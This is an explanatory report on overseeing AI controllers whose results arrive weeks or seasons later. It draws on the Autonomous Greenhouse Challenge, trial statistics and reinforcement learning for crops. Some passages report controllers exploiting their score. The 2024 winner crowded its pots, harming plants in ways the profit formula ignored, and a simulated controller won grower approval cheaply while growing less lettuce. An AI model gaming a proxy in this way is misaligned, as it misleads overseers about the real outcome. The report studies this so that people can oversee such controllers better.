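# Overseeing AI Controllers Whose Results Appear Weeks or Seasons Later

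## What changes when results arrive late

An AI controller is a computer system that repeatedly measures a process and chooses actions to steer it. A household thermostat is a very simple controller. More elaborate ones adjust the heating and fertiliser in a greenhouse, recommend drug doses for people with chronic illness, or calculate how many tonnes of fish a fleet may land. These controllers act every few minutes, days or weeks, but the outcome, the result that finally matters, comes much later. It might be the profit on a harvest, a patient's survival, or the state of a fish stock several years on. The feedback lag is the time between an action and the outcome by which people should judge it. If a farmer spreads nitrogen on wheat in April and weighs the grain in August, the lag is four months.

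During those four months, the person responsible for the controller has to decide whether to trust it, correct it or switch it off without knowing how well it has done. The problem is older than AI. Agronomists and the statisticians who run clinical trials have long had to act before their results came in, and they developed much of the useful mathematics. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem delayed feedback. According to *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026), a learner in this setting must keep making decisions without the most recent observations.

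### The control loop and its overseer

A control loop has four steps: measure, act, wait and judge. On an irrigated wheat field, a sensor reads the soil moisture, the controller orders ten millimetres of water, the crop grows, and a combine harvester eventually weighs the grain. With a thermostat, the wait lasts minutes, so people can judge its actions almost immediately. The wheat field's controller measures and acts every day, but people can judge the results only once a year, at harvest.

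The rule by which a controller chooses an action from what it observes is its policy. "If soil moisture is below 20% and the forecast is dry, irrigate" is a policy that fits on a card; a neural network with the same inputs and outputs is also a policy. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025), in *WOFOSTGym*, describe software for training farm policies in this way, and one of their example rewards is

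R = Yield − C × (F + I),

where F is the fertiliser applied, I is the irrigation water, and the constant C sets how heavily both count against the yield. The costs are known on the day. The yield is known only at harvest. And the reward need not match what the farmer wants: this one has no term for the condition of the soil in ten years' time.

Trial and error on real land is mostly impractical because, as Solow and colleagues point out, growing seasons are too long and free experimentation can kill crops and degrade soil. Researchers therefore use a simulator, a computer model of the process that can run through a season of wheat in moments. A digital twin is a simulator fitted to one particular field, greenhouse or patient and regularly updated with its data, such as a model of one vineyard that a grower corrects each spring with the actual date of bud break. The sim-to-real gap is the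 difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the world. If a policy earns 10% more than the usual practice on simulated wheat but 2% more on real wheat, the gap is eight percentage points.

The overseer's three jobs are to approve the controller, to watch it, and to stop or correct it. The last two correspond to monitoring and intervening in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour and comparing it with benchmarks such as performance thresholds or professional norms. Intervening ranges from correcting one output to halting the process or retraining the system. The most direct intervention is an override, in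 which a human decision replaces the controller's action, as when a grower closes the vents that the software has just opened.

People in these jobs see the system at different levels of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Delayed results make each job harder in a different way.

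If results came within a day, a buyer could try a controller for a fortnight before approving it. When results take a season, a single trial takes a year, so approval usually has to rest on evidence from somewhere other than the buyer's own field.

Watching a controller is less informative when the overseer can't yet see the outcome. The overseer sees temperatures, doses and valve settings, and perhaps an early measure, also called a proxy or surrogate. This is something observed soon after the action and used in place of the outcome, as leaf colour in May is used for grain yield in August. Without the yield itself, the natural benchmark is what an experienced grower would have done. But a controller that is using a better method and one that is faulty both depart from that benchmark, so the overseer can't use it to tell them apart.

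An override can still change the controller's next action, but it cannot undo earlier actions that are still taking effect in the soil or the bloodstream. It also makes the controller's performance harder to judge. If the grower takes over in June, the August yield depends partly on the grower's decisions, and nobody can say what the controller would have achieved alone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs if approval is to be more than a formality: evidence good enough to act on, enough time to weigh it, the power to step in, and some way to change the result. In a slow process such as growing wheat, the overseer has weeks to think and full authority to shut the controller down, but the evidence arrives only when it is too late to change that harvest.

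### Decisions made before the first result

If a controller makes r decisions a day and each result takes L days to arrive, it will have made r × L decisions before the first result comes in. The figures below are round numbers for illustration.

| Controller | Decisions a day (r) | Lag in days (L) | Decisions before the first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse climate, set every five minutes | 288 | 150 | 43,200 |
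| Field irrigation, set daily | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Drug dose for one patient, set weekly | 1/7 | 90 | about 13 |
| Fishing quota, set yearly | 1/365 | 1,825 | 5 |

The product measures exposure rather than danger, because five bad fishing quotas can do more harm than thousands of slightly wrong vent settings. It grows with every copy of the controller, so the weekly dosing program makes about 13 blind decisions for one patient and nearly 13,000 for a thousand.

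The backlog still doesn't clear when the first result arrives. As long as the controller keeps acting at the same rate, about r × L of its decisions are always awaiting results. Clinical trials have the same backlog. Mukherjee and Wason (2026), in *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput*, studied trials that test several treatments at once against a shared control group and drop the weak ones early. Their term for participants still awaiting results is "pipeline" participants. With ten recruits a month, a six-month delay, three treatments and a control group, the pipeline holds 60 people, 15 in each group. If the trial then drops a treatment, it does so without results from the 15 pipeline participants in that group.

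The organisers can pause recruitment until the results come in, which prolongs the trial, or keep recruiting, which adds participants whose results are still pending. Mukherjee and Wason simulated the effect of continuing. When none of the treatments worked, a trial recruiting ten people a month could evaluate about 17 treatments per thousand participants if results were immediate, but only 11.5 if they took 18 months. At two recruits a month, the same delay reduced the number only from 17 to about 15, so delay does more harm when recruitment is faster. Earlier work cited in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of sample size* (2026) suggests that a delay longer than half the recruitment period can eliminate all the benefit of adapting a trial early.

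Greenhouse control can't be paused the way a trial pauses recruitment, because the plants need heat tonight regardless of the evidence so far. The closest option is to return to a method that people already trust. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) gives a standard medical treatment and a compliant control rule as examples of such a vetted baseline.

### How much evidence one season gives

Suppose the overseer is patient and waits for the harvest. One harvest may still settle very little, because plots of land differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the controller. The usual formula for comparing two groups, which Piepho, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *One, two, three*, set out for agricultural trials, is

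n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

Here n is the number of plots in each arm (one under the new controller, one under the old practice), σ is the standard deviation of yield between plots that receive the same treatment, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants come from the normal distribution: 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

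If plot yields have a standard deviation of 10% of the average, detecting a 5% gain takes n = 2 × 7.84 × 100/25 = 62.7, or 63 plots per arm and 126 in all, each occupied for a season. A research station with room for six plots per arm would need eleven seasons. The formula slightly underestimates the number of plots needed. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* uses the exact method for the same ratio of difference to standard deviation and gets 64 per arm.

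A 10% spread is, if anything, optimistic. Taylor, Payton and Raun collected 220 wheat trials on fertiliser, weeds and tillage, and found an average spread of 13.3%, with individual trials ranging from 3% to 62%. At 13.3%, the requirement rises to 111 plots per arm. The trials in their collection averaged fewer than four replications, and Iowa State University Extension's *Conducting On-Farm Trials* (2019) advises farmers to start with at least four. With four replications and a 10% spread, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is about 20%. An ordinary farm trial would therefore expose a disastrous controller but would probably miss one that loses 5% of the crop every year.

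A trial needs fewer plots if each plot under the controller sits beside one under the old practice. The two plots have much the same soil, so the analyst can compare yields within each pair. Where neighbours share half of the variance, 32 pairs can detect the same effect as 63 unpaired plots per arm. Measuring more plants in the same plot helps much less because, as Piepho and colleagues explain, the number of replications is the number of units that independently received a treatment. A greenhouse compartment under one controller counts as one replication, even if it holds a thousand tomato plants.

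More land cannot fully replace more years, either. For trials of crop varieties at several sites over several years, Piepho and colleagues give the variance of the difference between two varieties as

2(σ²gs/ns + σ²gy/ny + σ²gsy/(ns·ny) + σ²e/(ns·ny·nr)),

with ns sites, ny years and nr plots per site. The term σ²gy measures how far the varieties respond differently to different years, and only ny divides it. The same arithmetic applies to controllers. If the year-to-year part has a standard deviation of 3%, a single season leaves a standard error of at least 4.2 percentage points, however many fields take part, and that is nearly the size of the 5% gain under test. A company can rent a thousand fields this summer, but it gets only this summer's weather.

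### Late, rare and untraceable results

The phrase "poor feedback", which people often use to describe slow processes, covers three separate difficulties. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers often confuse two of them, delayed rewards and sparse rewards.

A result is late when the action reliably has an effect but the effect takes time to show, as with nitrogen on wheat. A result is rare when most actions make no difference to it. A frost alarm in an orchard matters on perhaps one night in several years, though the grower learns by morning whether it worked. A result is untraceable when it arrives without any sign of which action caused it. For example, the 120 irrigation decisions in the table above lead to a single weighbridge reading. Working out which of them raised or lowered that reading is called credit assignment.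 According to the survey, most learning methods use recency as a shortcut, so they may credit the last watering before harvest with the effect of the April fertiliser.

In theory, delay alone adds little to a learner's losses over a long run. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) starts with a learner that chooses repeatedly among K options over T rounds. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best option. With immediate results, the worst-case regret grows roughly as √(KT log T). Earlier researchers had shown that if results arrive late but are labelled with the action that produced them, the delay adds only a term proportional to K times the average delay. That term does not grow with T, so it becomes a smaller share of the worst-case regret as the number of rounds increases.

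Late results seem much harder to learn from when they can't be traced to the actions that caused them. Pike-Burke and colleagues give the example of a patient whose health changes after several treatments, when a doctor cannot tell which treatment was responsible. In their method, the learner repeats one action for a long stretch, so that most of the results arriving in that stretch come from that action, and ignores results from a buffer period between stretches. If the average delay is known, the learner performs nearly as well as it would if each result were labelled with the action that caused it.

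The theorem's practical lesson is to change one thing and then leave it alone for longer than the lag. But the theorem assumes a great many rounds, and a farmer may see only thirty or forty harvests in a working life. It also assumes that actions don't change the state of the world, so the same options are open in the next round, which isn't true of farms or patients. Solow and colleagues list delayed feedback, sparse reward and hidden soil and crop conditions as problems that occur together in agriculture.

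### Actions that cannot be taken back

An action is correctable if a later action can repair its effect. If the controller waters too little on Monday, it can water more on Tuesday. An irreversible action causes a loss that no later action can repair, such as a dead crop or a collapsed fishery.

Delays matter more for irreversible actions because a result is useful only for what people can still change when they get it. If a controller repeats a correctable mistake up to r times a day and people discover it after L days, the harm is up to r × L repetitions plus the work of repair. Discovering an irreversible mistake can't help the crop or patient already affected, though it may help next year's crop or the next patient.

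Many actions can be corrected only for a limited time. A farmer who missed a nitrogen dose in April can make it up in May, but by July it is too late. An overseer can wait for the result of an action if it will arrive while repair is still possible. Otherwise, the overseer has to judge the action before it is taken, or at least before the period for repair ends.

Small actions can also add up to irreversible harm. A controller that irrigates with slightly salty water does no visible harm on any one day, but after some years the field may be ruined. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, describes the same gradual drift into unsafe conditions, where harm is delayed and hard to attribute. For this reason, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing whole sequences of decisions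 and checking whether they are weakening the institution's ability to reconstruct and undo what the system has done.

### Four substitutes for waiting

An overseer who cannot wait for the outcome needs other evidence. Simulation runs the controller through many artificial seasons or patients in advance, but its value depends on how closely the model resembles real ones. Old records allow off-policy evaluation, which uses decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would have done. For example, a hospital can use the charts of patients treated by doctors to estimate how a dosing program would have done. Early measures are available within days or weeks, but using them assumes that whatever improves the measure also improves the outcome. A competent person with good tools can also inspect the decisions themselves, checking whether each action looks sensible before anyone knows how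 it turned out. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) favours this approach for long tasks whose outcomes are not available.

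## Greenhouses run by algorithms from planting to harvest

An overseer can still wait for the outcome if somebody is willing to risk a crop. Since 2018, Wageningen University & Research, a Dutch agricultural university and research institute, has run the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in which teams put their software in charge of real plants and the organisers calculate the profit after the harvest. Each team gets its own 96 m² compartment in a research greenhouse at Bleiswijk. The software sends settings for heating, vents, screens, lamps, carbon dioxide and watering to an ordinary commercial climate computer, which reads them every five minutes and operates the equipment. There have been four editions, and the university's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* page announces a fifth for 2026.

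Few greenhouse controllers are tested for this long. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, a 2026 paper, compares three kinds of controller over a single simulated day, because longer simulations would take too much computing. Tomatoes take weeks to ripen, so a one-day run can't include a harvest. Outside the competition, Wageningen University & Research has also let reinforcement learning control the climate of a semi-commercial cucumber greenhouse, and its *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* reports a productive crop.

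### Software against growers, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 five teams grew cucumbers for four months, while three commercial growers ran a sixth compartment by hand (Hemming, Righini and colleagues, 2020, *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence*). In 2020 five teams grew cherry tomatoes for six months, again beside a compartment run by growers. The table gives net profit in euros per square metre over the whole crop, with cucumber figures from *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and tomato figures from *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020).

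| Edition | Best AI team | Human growers | Other AI teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, cucumber | 24.78 | 21.18 | 20.03, 17.15, 15.10, 7.38 |
| 2020, cherry tomato | 6.86 | 3.10 | 6.27, 3.59, 3.35, 3.19 |

Four of the five AI teams earned less than the growers in 2018. The winner, Sonoma, earned 17% more than the growers. It spent about €2 more per square metre on electricity for artificial light, and its crop brought in €5.66 more per square metre. Much of Sonoma's method was an expert policy that the team had written by hand, and it did not rely on the software to keep learning during the season. The last-place team, deep_greens, had trouble with its remote connection in October. Its plants got very little water for several days, and the harvest never caught up.

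All five AI teams made a higher net profit than the growers in 2020, but three of them did so by less than €0.50 per square metre. The growers took in €35.56 per square metre and kept €3.10, so 1.4% more income would have brought them level with third place. They also had the highest labour bill, because they had doubled the number of stems late in the season. People still took part in every AI team's decisions, according to Hemming and colleagues, so the growers lost to people using software.

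In the published accounts for 2020, the winner's income minus its costs comes to €11.15 per square metre, but its reported profit is €6.86. The cost column probably leaves out the young plants, because in every compartment the difference equals the price of 1.3 to 1.95 plants per square metre. The growers come last whichever way profit is calculated.

A harvest gives one total per compartment, so it can't show which settings accounted for the earnings. To find out, the organisers fed the recorded settings into a crop model and varied them. By the model's estimate, better-timed lamps could have added about €1.40 per square metre for the 2020 winner, more than changes to temperature or carbon dioxide would have. However, the model missed a surge in yield during the last two weeks.

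The 2022 Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge used lettuce, which grows quickly enough for two crops. According to *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (2023), the teams tried their software on a practice crop in late winter, then grew the crop that decided the competition in early summer. The practice crop let them find faults that a simulator would miss, although the weather was very different by the second crop. HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reported that Koala, an American team, won by saving on heat and carbon dioxide, and that it used no LED lighting.

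### Frozen software in 2024

The 2024 crop was dwarf tomato, a small potted plant whose fruit workers pick all at once. An online round had cut 23 entrants to five, according to Wageningen University & Research's *These 5 teams are to compete in 4th edition* (2024). The organisers ran the sixth compartment, called the Reference, with their own algorithm. Nobody grew a crop by hand for comparison, so the 2024 results can't show whether the software did better than a grower would have.

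Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*. They organised it and built the Reference algorithm. The teams began with a greenhouse simulator, a crop model and records from a crop grown the year before. From 15 August they could practise operating their compartments remotely. Staff moved the young plants in on 3 September, and the teams could still correct their software for nearly two weeks after that.

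From 15 September, the organisers barred the teams from changing their code. The teams were never allowed into the greenhouse. Each program ran on a virtual machine that could exchange data only with the greenhouse platform and the store of camera images. It set the climate and the watering, and sent staff instructions on when to move the pots further apart and when to harvest. The first harvests came in mid-November, 70 days after planting. By then each program had run through nearly 17,000 five-minute steps since 15 September. There was only one crop cycle, so the teams had no second attempt.

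Freezing the software removes most of the confusion caused by overrides. In this trial, the final profit reflected the software, apart from three interventions. Freezing also prevents developers from adjusting the program during the season to improve its result. However, the result is evidence about only one version of the program, so if the developer updates it before the next planting, a buyer will have no harvest results for the new version.

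The organisers also collected measurements that they withheld from the software. On 7 October, 22 October and 5 November, staff picked and weighed the fruit of six plants. Maree and colleagues later used these records to estimate when each crop should have been harvested.

### How the organisers calculated profit

The score was net profit per square metre of greenhouse per day. Worked out for a single pot, it comes to

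Net profit = (G − Σ(F + V_d)a_d) / Σa_d,

with both sums running over every day d from planting to harvest. G is the price of the plant at harvest minus €0.75 for the seedling, pot and soil. F is the daily fixed cost per square metre, which rises with the lamp capacity installed and the number of times the pots are moved apart. V_d is that day's spending on electricity, heating and carbon dioxide, and a_d is the floor area that the pot takes up. Dividing by Σa_d rewards software that harvests early and packs the pots closely.

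The price depended on the ripe fruit. A plant with less than a third of its fruit ripe was unsellable and earned nothing. Above that, the price rose with the weight of ripe fruit up to 150 g per pot, and drier fruit, a sign of quality, earned more. All six algorithms made a profit:

| Algorithm | Pots per m² (average) | Days to harvest | Gains per pot (€) | Costs per pot (€) | Net profit (€ per m² per day) |
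|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 39.7 | 70 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| MuGrow | 33.1 | 70 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Trigger | 33.4 | 80 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Reference | 25.3 | 74 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Agrifusion | 25.0 | 78 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Tomatonuts | 23.0 | 80 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The gains per pot are almost the same because every crop had passed the 150 g limit, so extra fruit earned nothing. The teams' results differed because of cost and space. IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University in China, kept its pots crowded together until 20 October and spent about €0.25 per square metre per day. With the same spending and only 25 pots per square metre, it would have earned about €0.13, the same as the Reference. Most of its lead therefore came from one decision about spacing, and the thousands of small climate adjustments seem to have mattered much less.

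### Rules for stepping in

The teams could follow their crops only through a public dashboard, which showed the last two days of data and running totals for energy and costs. A team that saw a catastrophic failure could ask the organisers to intervene. They agreed only if the whole crop was at risk, for example because the screens never opened or the watering had stopped, or if something outside the team's control had gone wrong. An intervention cost the team €0.10 per pot at harvest. (The profits in the table leave this penalty out.)

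That price seems well chosen. Paying it would have taken about a sixth of the winner's profit per pot and most of Tomatonuts', which discourages tinkering. But a team whose crop dies loses the €0.75 already spent on each plant as well as the running costs, so a team facing that loss should always pay.

The algorithm from Trigger's team based watering on the reading of a scale under some of the pots. The team had left written instructions for changing the number of pots on the scale as staff spaced the plants out, but the algorithm still misinterpreted the readings and stopped watering altogether. The team had to ask and pay for an intervention, and the crop survived and made a profit.

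In two of the six compartments, people rather than software set the final harvest date. Near the end of the season, the Trigger and Tomatonuts teams both decided to harvest earlier than planned. Trigger's team said its image software was misjudging the reds in the camera pictures. Tomatonuts' team harvested about ten days early because it feared that whiteflies would damage the fruit, although Wageningen's pest experts did not consider the infestation risky. Even after these changes, both crops stayed in the greenhouse for 80 days, longer than any other.

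### Why every harvest was late

Maree and colleagues used the withheld fruit measurements to calculate that all six crops should have been harvested 5 to 11 days earlier. Harvesting on the best date would have raised IDEAS's profit by 17%, from €0.34 to about €0.40, and MuGrow's by 50%. They assumed that fruit ripened steadily between measurements and that its quality would have been the same on the earlier date. Waiting may also have wasted some fruit, since staff saw that tomatoes had dropped off the plants by the final harvest.

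Part of the trouble was that each compartment had only one camera, about 1.5 m above the plants and pointing straight down. Teams could install extra sensors but no extra cameras. The camera took colour and depth pictures every hour, but the leaves and upper fruit hid the lower clusters, especially where the plants stood close together, so the software had to estimate ripeness from pictures that showed only the top of the crop. Silke Hemming, who leads the Challenge, explained in Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) that lettuce had been easier because it is ready when it reaches the right weight. A tomato plant's weight doesn't show whether its fruit is ripe.

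Harvesting late may also have been sensible because each extra day cost only a little, while harvesting before a third of the fruit was ripe would have made the whole crop worthless. At IDEAS's density and costs, an unsellable crop would have lost about €0.67 per square metre per day. IDEAS would have earned €0.40 by harvesting on the best date and earned €0.34 by waiting. On those rough figures, waiting had the higher expected profit if the chance of an unsellable crop on the earlier date was more than about 6%.

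Caution can explain some of the delay, but probably not all of it. By harvest, at least 76% of the fruit in every compartment was ripe, and the average weight of ripe tomatoes per pot ranged from 219 g to 283 g, when 150 g earned the full price. Maree and colleagues suggest both deliberate caution and the difficulty of judging ripeness as explanations.

A grower could have settled the matter by lifting a few leaves. The organisers' own sample on 5 November, a week before the first harvests, provided the information the software lacked. In commercial use, an overseer could pick a few plants each week near the end of the season and adjust the harvest date based on what they show. The dashboard was enough to reveal that the watering had stopped, since that fault shows up within a day or two, but every reading looks normal when the harvest date is a week too late.

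### One compartment for each strategy

In every edition, each strategy was tested in only one compartment, so it had only one replication. In 2024 the organisers assigned the compartments at random, which prevents favouritism but can't be used to measure how much two compartments would differ under identical control.

Nobody ran two compartments the same way, so the variation in income between identically run compartments is unknown. If it were 5%, the difference between Sonoma and the growers in 2018 would have a standard deviation of about €3.30 per square metre, nearly as large as Sonoma's lead of €3.60. In 2024, the organisers left two of the greenhouse block's eight compartments empty. Running the Reference algorithm in those two, as well as in its own compartment, would have given a first estimate of this variation.

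Luck could affect the 2024 ranking less because the score counts ripe fruit only up to a limit per pot. Beyond that limit, another 20 g makes no difference. Costs also depend mainly on the settings that the software chose. But the limit makes the 2024 score a poor measure of which algorithm grew the most fruit.

All six crops grew in the same autumn, so the results also don't show how performance would vary with the weather. Comparing the four editions doesn't show this either, because the organisers changed the crop, the season and the rules each time. Maree and colleagues calculate that IDEAS's method would produce 45 kg of tomatoes per square metre per year, against about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes in lit greenhouses. Their calculation assumes that one 70-day autumn crop could be repeated all year, with no days lost between crops and no bad seasons.

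The teams' comments suggest that they learned things from the trial that they had not learned from a simulator. HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that the Tomatonuts team found a large difference between simulated and real greenhouses, and that the Trigger team had known too little about the greenhouse's technical systems.

### Harms that the score ignored

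Crowding made IDEAS the winner, but it also harmed the plants in ways that did not reduce the score. The plants stretched and tangled as they competed for light, and staff had difficulty separating them on 20 October. Maree and colleagues also describe thin, unstable stems and yellowing lower leaves in the trial's densely planted crops.

Growers sell this tomato variety as a whole plant. In Wageningen University & Research's *Greenhouse competition*, the organisers describe the aim as a pot with both ripe and almost-ripe tomatoes, so that buyers can watch the last ones redden at home. Its value is mostly ornamental, but Maree and colleagues found no clear way to measure that from pictures or weights, so they paid for ripe fruit instead. A spindly plant with nearly all its tomatoes already red scores well but might sell badly. Even a test that runs to harvest can therefore rely on a proxy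 for the plant's value.

The profit formula also leaves out labour for harvesting, transport and insurance. People mostly managed the pests. Staff inspected the plants and handled biological pest control, and the teams earned bonus points for choosing suitable treatments each week. A controller that saved money by weakening its plants' resistance to disease might still have won if no disease arrived that autumn.

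One remedy is to build limits on known harms into the controller. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) trains a controller to maximise profit while keeping its total climate violations, such as spells of excessive heat or humidity, under a limit. The usual approach subtracts a fixed penalty from profit for each violation, so a controller may learn to accept violations that add more to profit than the penalty subtracts. However, limits protect only against harms that somebody has thought to list. A limit on climate violations would not have stopped IDEAS from crowding its pots.

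### Auditing the reward before planting

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize a single number, the reward, but a high reward does not show how the controller obtained it. Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, propose splitting the reward into named parts that an engineer can inspect. They use seven, covering temperature comfort, the direction of heating and venting, carbon dioxide, humidity, light, screens and the overall use of equipment. Carbon dioxide dosing, for instance, is rewarded only in daylight with the vents mostly closed, when plants can use the gas and little of it escapes. In training, the usual simulator reward, based on crop growth and energy cost, had a weight of 0.7 and the sum of the seven parts a weight of 0.3.

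The controllers still learned with the added reward parts, and all nine did better in simulation than the standard rule-based controller. Bie and colleagues then approximated each controller with decision trees, which are short sets of if-then rules, at most four questions deep. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the controller's actions that the rules reproduce. With the seven-part reward, R² rose from 0.65 to 0.84 for the heat-saving screen, from 0.63 to 0.84 for the lamps and from 0.59 to 0.75 for the blackout screen.

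A grower can read rules that short and object to them before any plants are at risk. For example, the most important input in the rules for the lamps was wind speed, and a grower would want that explained, because wind has no obvious bearing on how much light a tomato needs. The special reward may not be necessary for this kind of check, though. When Bie and colleagues adjusted the simulator to match climate records from the 2020 Challenge, short rules reproduced about 94% of the variation under either reward.

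They also applied the seven parts to the records of the 2018, 2020 and 2024 editions, to see whether the teams with better scores had grown more. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.83 for cucumbers, 0.20 for cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes. With only six cucumber compartments, even 0.83 could be due to chance (p = 0.058). An overseer can use the audit to see how a controller earns its reward, but on this evidence a good score does not predict a good harvest. Bie and colleagues ran no greenhouse trial of their own and offer the method as a check to make before one.

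### Growers in the training loop

Growers can also help while a controller is learning. *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (2025) recommends training on records of growers' decisions. Where no records exist, it suggests adding interim rewards based on farming knowledge, so the controller gets some guidance before the harvest.

Xiao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop interactive reinforcement learning for greenhouse climate control*, studied growers who give feedback while a controller is being trained. They point out that growers who wait for the final profit give accurate feedback, but too late for it to be much use. Growers who respond at once have to judge by something visible, such as how fast the crop is growing, and may praise actions that cost more than they earn.

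Their experiment used a simulated lettuce greenhouse and simulated growers, whose advice aimed at the fastest growth at that moment and ignored the cost. A controller trained on such feedback alone earned 0.71 guilders per square metre over a 56-day season (the model's prices are in the old Dutch currency). An ordinary controller trained on profit earned 1.91. Xiao and colleagues then tried three ways of combining the imperfect advice with the profit reward:

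| Method | Use of the grower's input | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | Makes recommended actions more likely during training | +8.4% |
| Control sharing | Sometimes replaces the controller's action with the one predicted to please the grower most | +6.8% |
| Reward shaping | Adds the grower's approval to the reward | −9.4% |

The results probably differed because the bad advice affected different parts of the learning process. In policy shaping and control sharing, it changed which actions the controller tried, but the controller still learned which actions to prefer based on profit. In reward shaping, the advice changed the goal itself. The controller earned approval at no cost by keeping temperature and carbon dioxide settings low at night, and it ended up with less lettuce. For slow processes, this suggests using a grower's quick judgement to propose actions but not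 to define success.

The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Each figure is the best of four settings for how much weight the advice carried, and in the other three, policy shaping improved profit by only 2% to 5%. The simulated growers were also available at every step of training runs that lasted 500,000 steps, with each step representing an hour in the greenhouse. Real growers would tire of the task long before that, so Xiao and colleagues include a second neural network that learns from a sample of a grower's answers to predict the rest.

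## Fertiliser and irrigation policies trained on simulated crops

A wheat field gives one harvest a year, which is far too little practice for a controller that learns by trial and error. Ding (2023), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, used a simulator to train a controller to water almond trees, and calculated that training it in a real orchard, at one decision a day, would have taken 384 years. Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, also used a simulator, and trained each of their winter wheat policies on three million weekly decisions, or some 70,000 harvests if a season lasts about 42 weeks.

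### The simulators and the decision problem

Each simulator runs a crop growth model, a set of equations that updates the state of the plant and the soil one day at a time. The model uses the day's sunshine, temperature and rain, and the water and nitrogen in the soil, to calculate how much the leaves, roots and grain grow and how much nitrogen washes away. Machine-learning researchers have wrapped several of these models in software that lets a standard learning program send an action and receive new readings and a reward.

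| Software | Crop model inside | Crops | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gym-DSSAT | DSSAT | Maize | Nitrogen and water, daily |
| CropGym | WOFOST | Winter wheat | Nitrogen, weekly |
| CyclesGym | Cycles | Maize and soybeans, over several years | Nitrogen, weekly; crop and planting date, yearly |
| WOFOSTGym | WOFOST, extended to perennials | 23 annual and 2 perennial crops | Nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water, daily |

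The state is the full condition of the field on a given day. In WOFOSTGym it consists of 203 numbers for the crop and soil and seven for the weather. Solow and colleagues give the policy only about a dozen of these, because a farmer can't measure most of the rest. An action is an amount of fertiliser or water, which may be zero.

The reward arrives very unevenly. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, uses these prices for maize in Florida, in dollars per hectare:

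daily reward = −0.79N − 1.10W − wL, plus 0.158Y on harvest day.

N is the nitrogen applied that day in kilograms, W the irrigation in millimetres, L the nitrate leached from the soil, w the penalty on leaching, and Y the yield in kilograms. A season with 200 kg of nitrogen and 100 mm of water costs $268, spread over many days. An 11,000 kg harvest then brings in $1,738 on a single day. Until then, the controller receives only costs, so doing nothing looks like the best policy.

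### How the harvest affects the value of an early action

Reinforcement learning judges an action by the rewards that follow it. Balderas, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management*, give the usual measure, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and the discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Discounting makes learning more stable, because the distant future is noisy, but its effect compounds over a growing season. With a daily γ of 0.99, a harvest worth 1,000 after 150 days counts as about 221 at planting, compared with about 861 when γ is 0.999.

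The choice of discount factor can reverse a decision. Suppose a dose of fertiliser at planting costs 100 and adds 300 to the value of the harvest. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, the extra grain counts as 258, so the dose is worth buying. At 0.99 it counts as 66, and the controller will learn not to apply the dose. A factor of 0.99 a day corresponds to an interest rate of about 3,800% a year, and even 0.999 corresponds to 44%. No farmer discounts money this steeply.

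Yang used a discount factor of 0.99 with daily decisions and seasons of up to 200 days, so at planting, a harvest on day 200 counts for 13% of its value. Baja and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, which is possible because a wheat season has a definite end. An overseer should also check how often the controller acts, because the discount applies once per decision. With weekly decisions, a discount factor of 0.99 would leave 806 of the 1,000.

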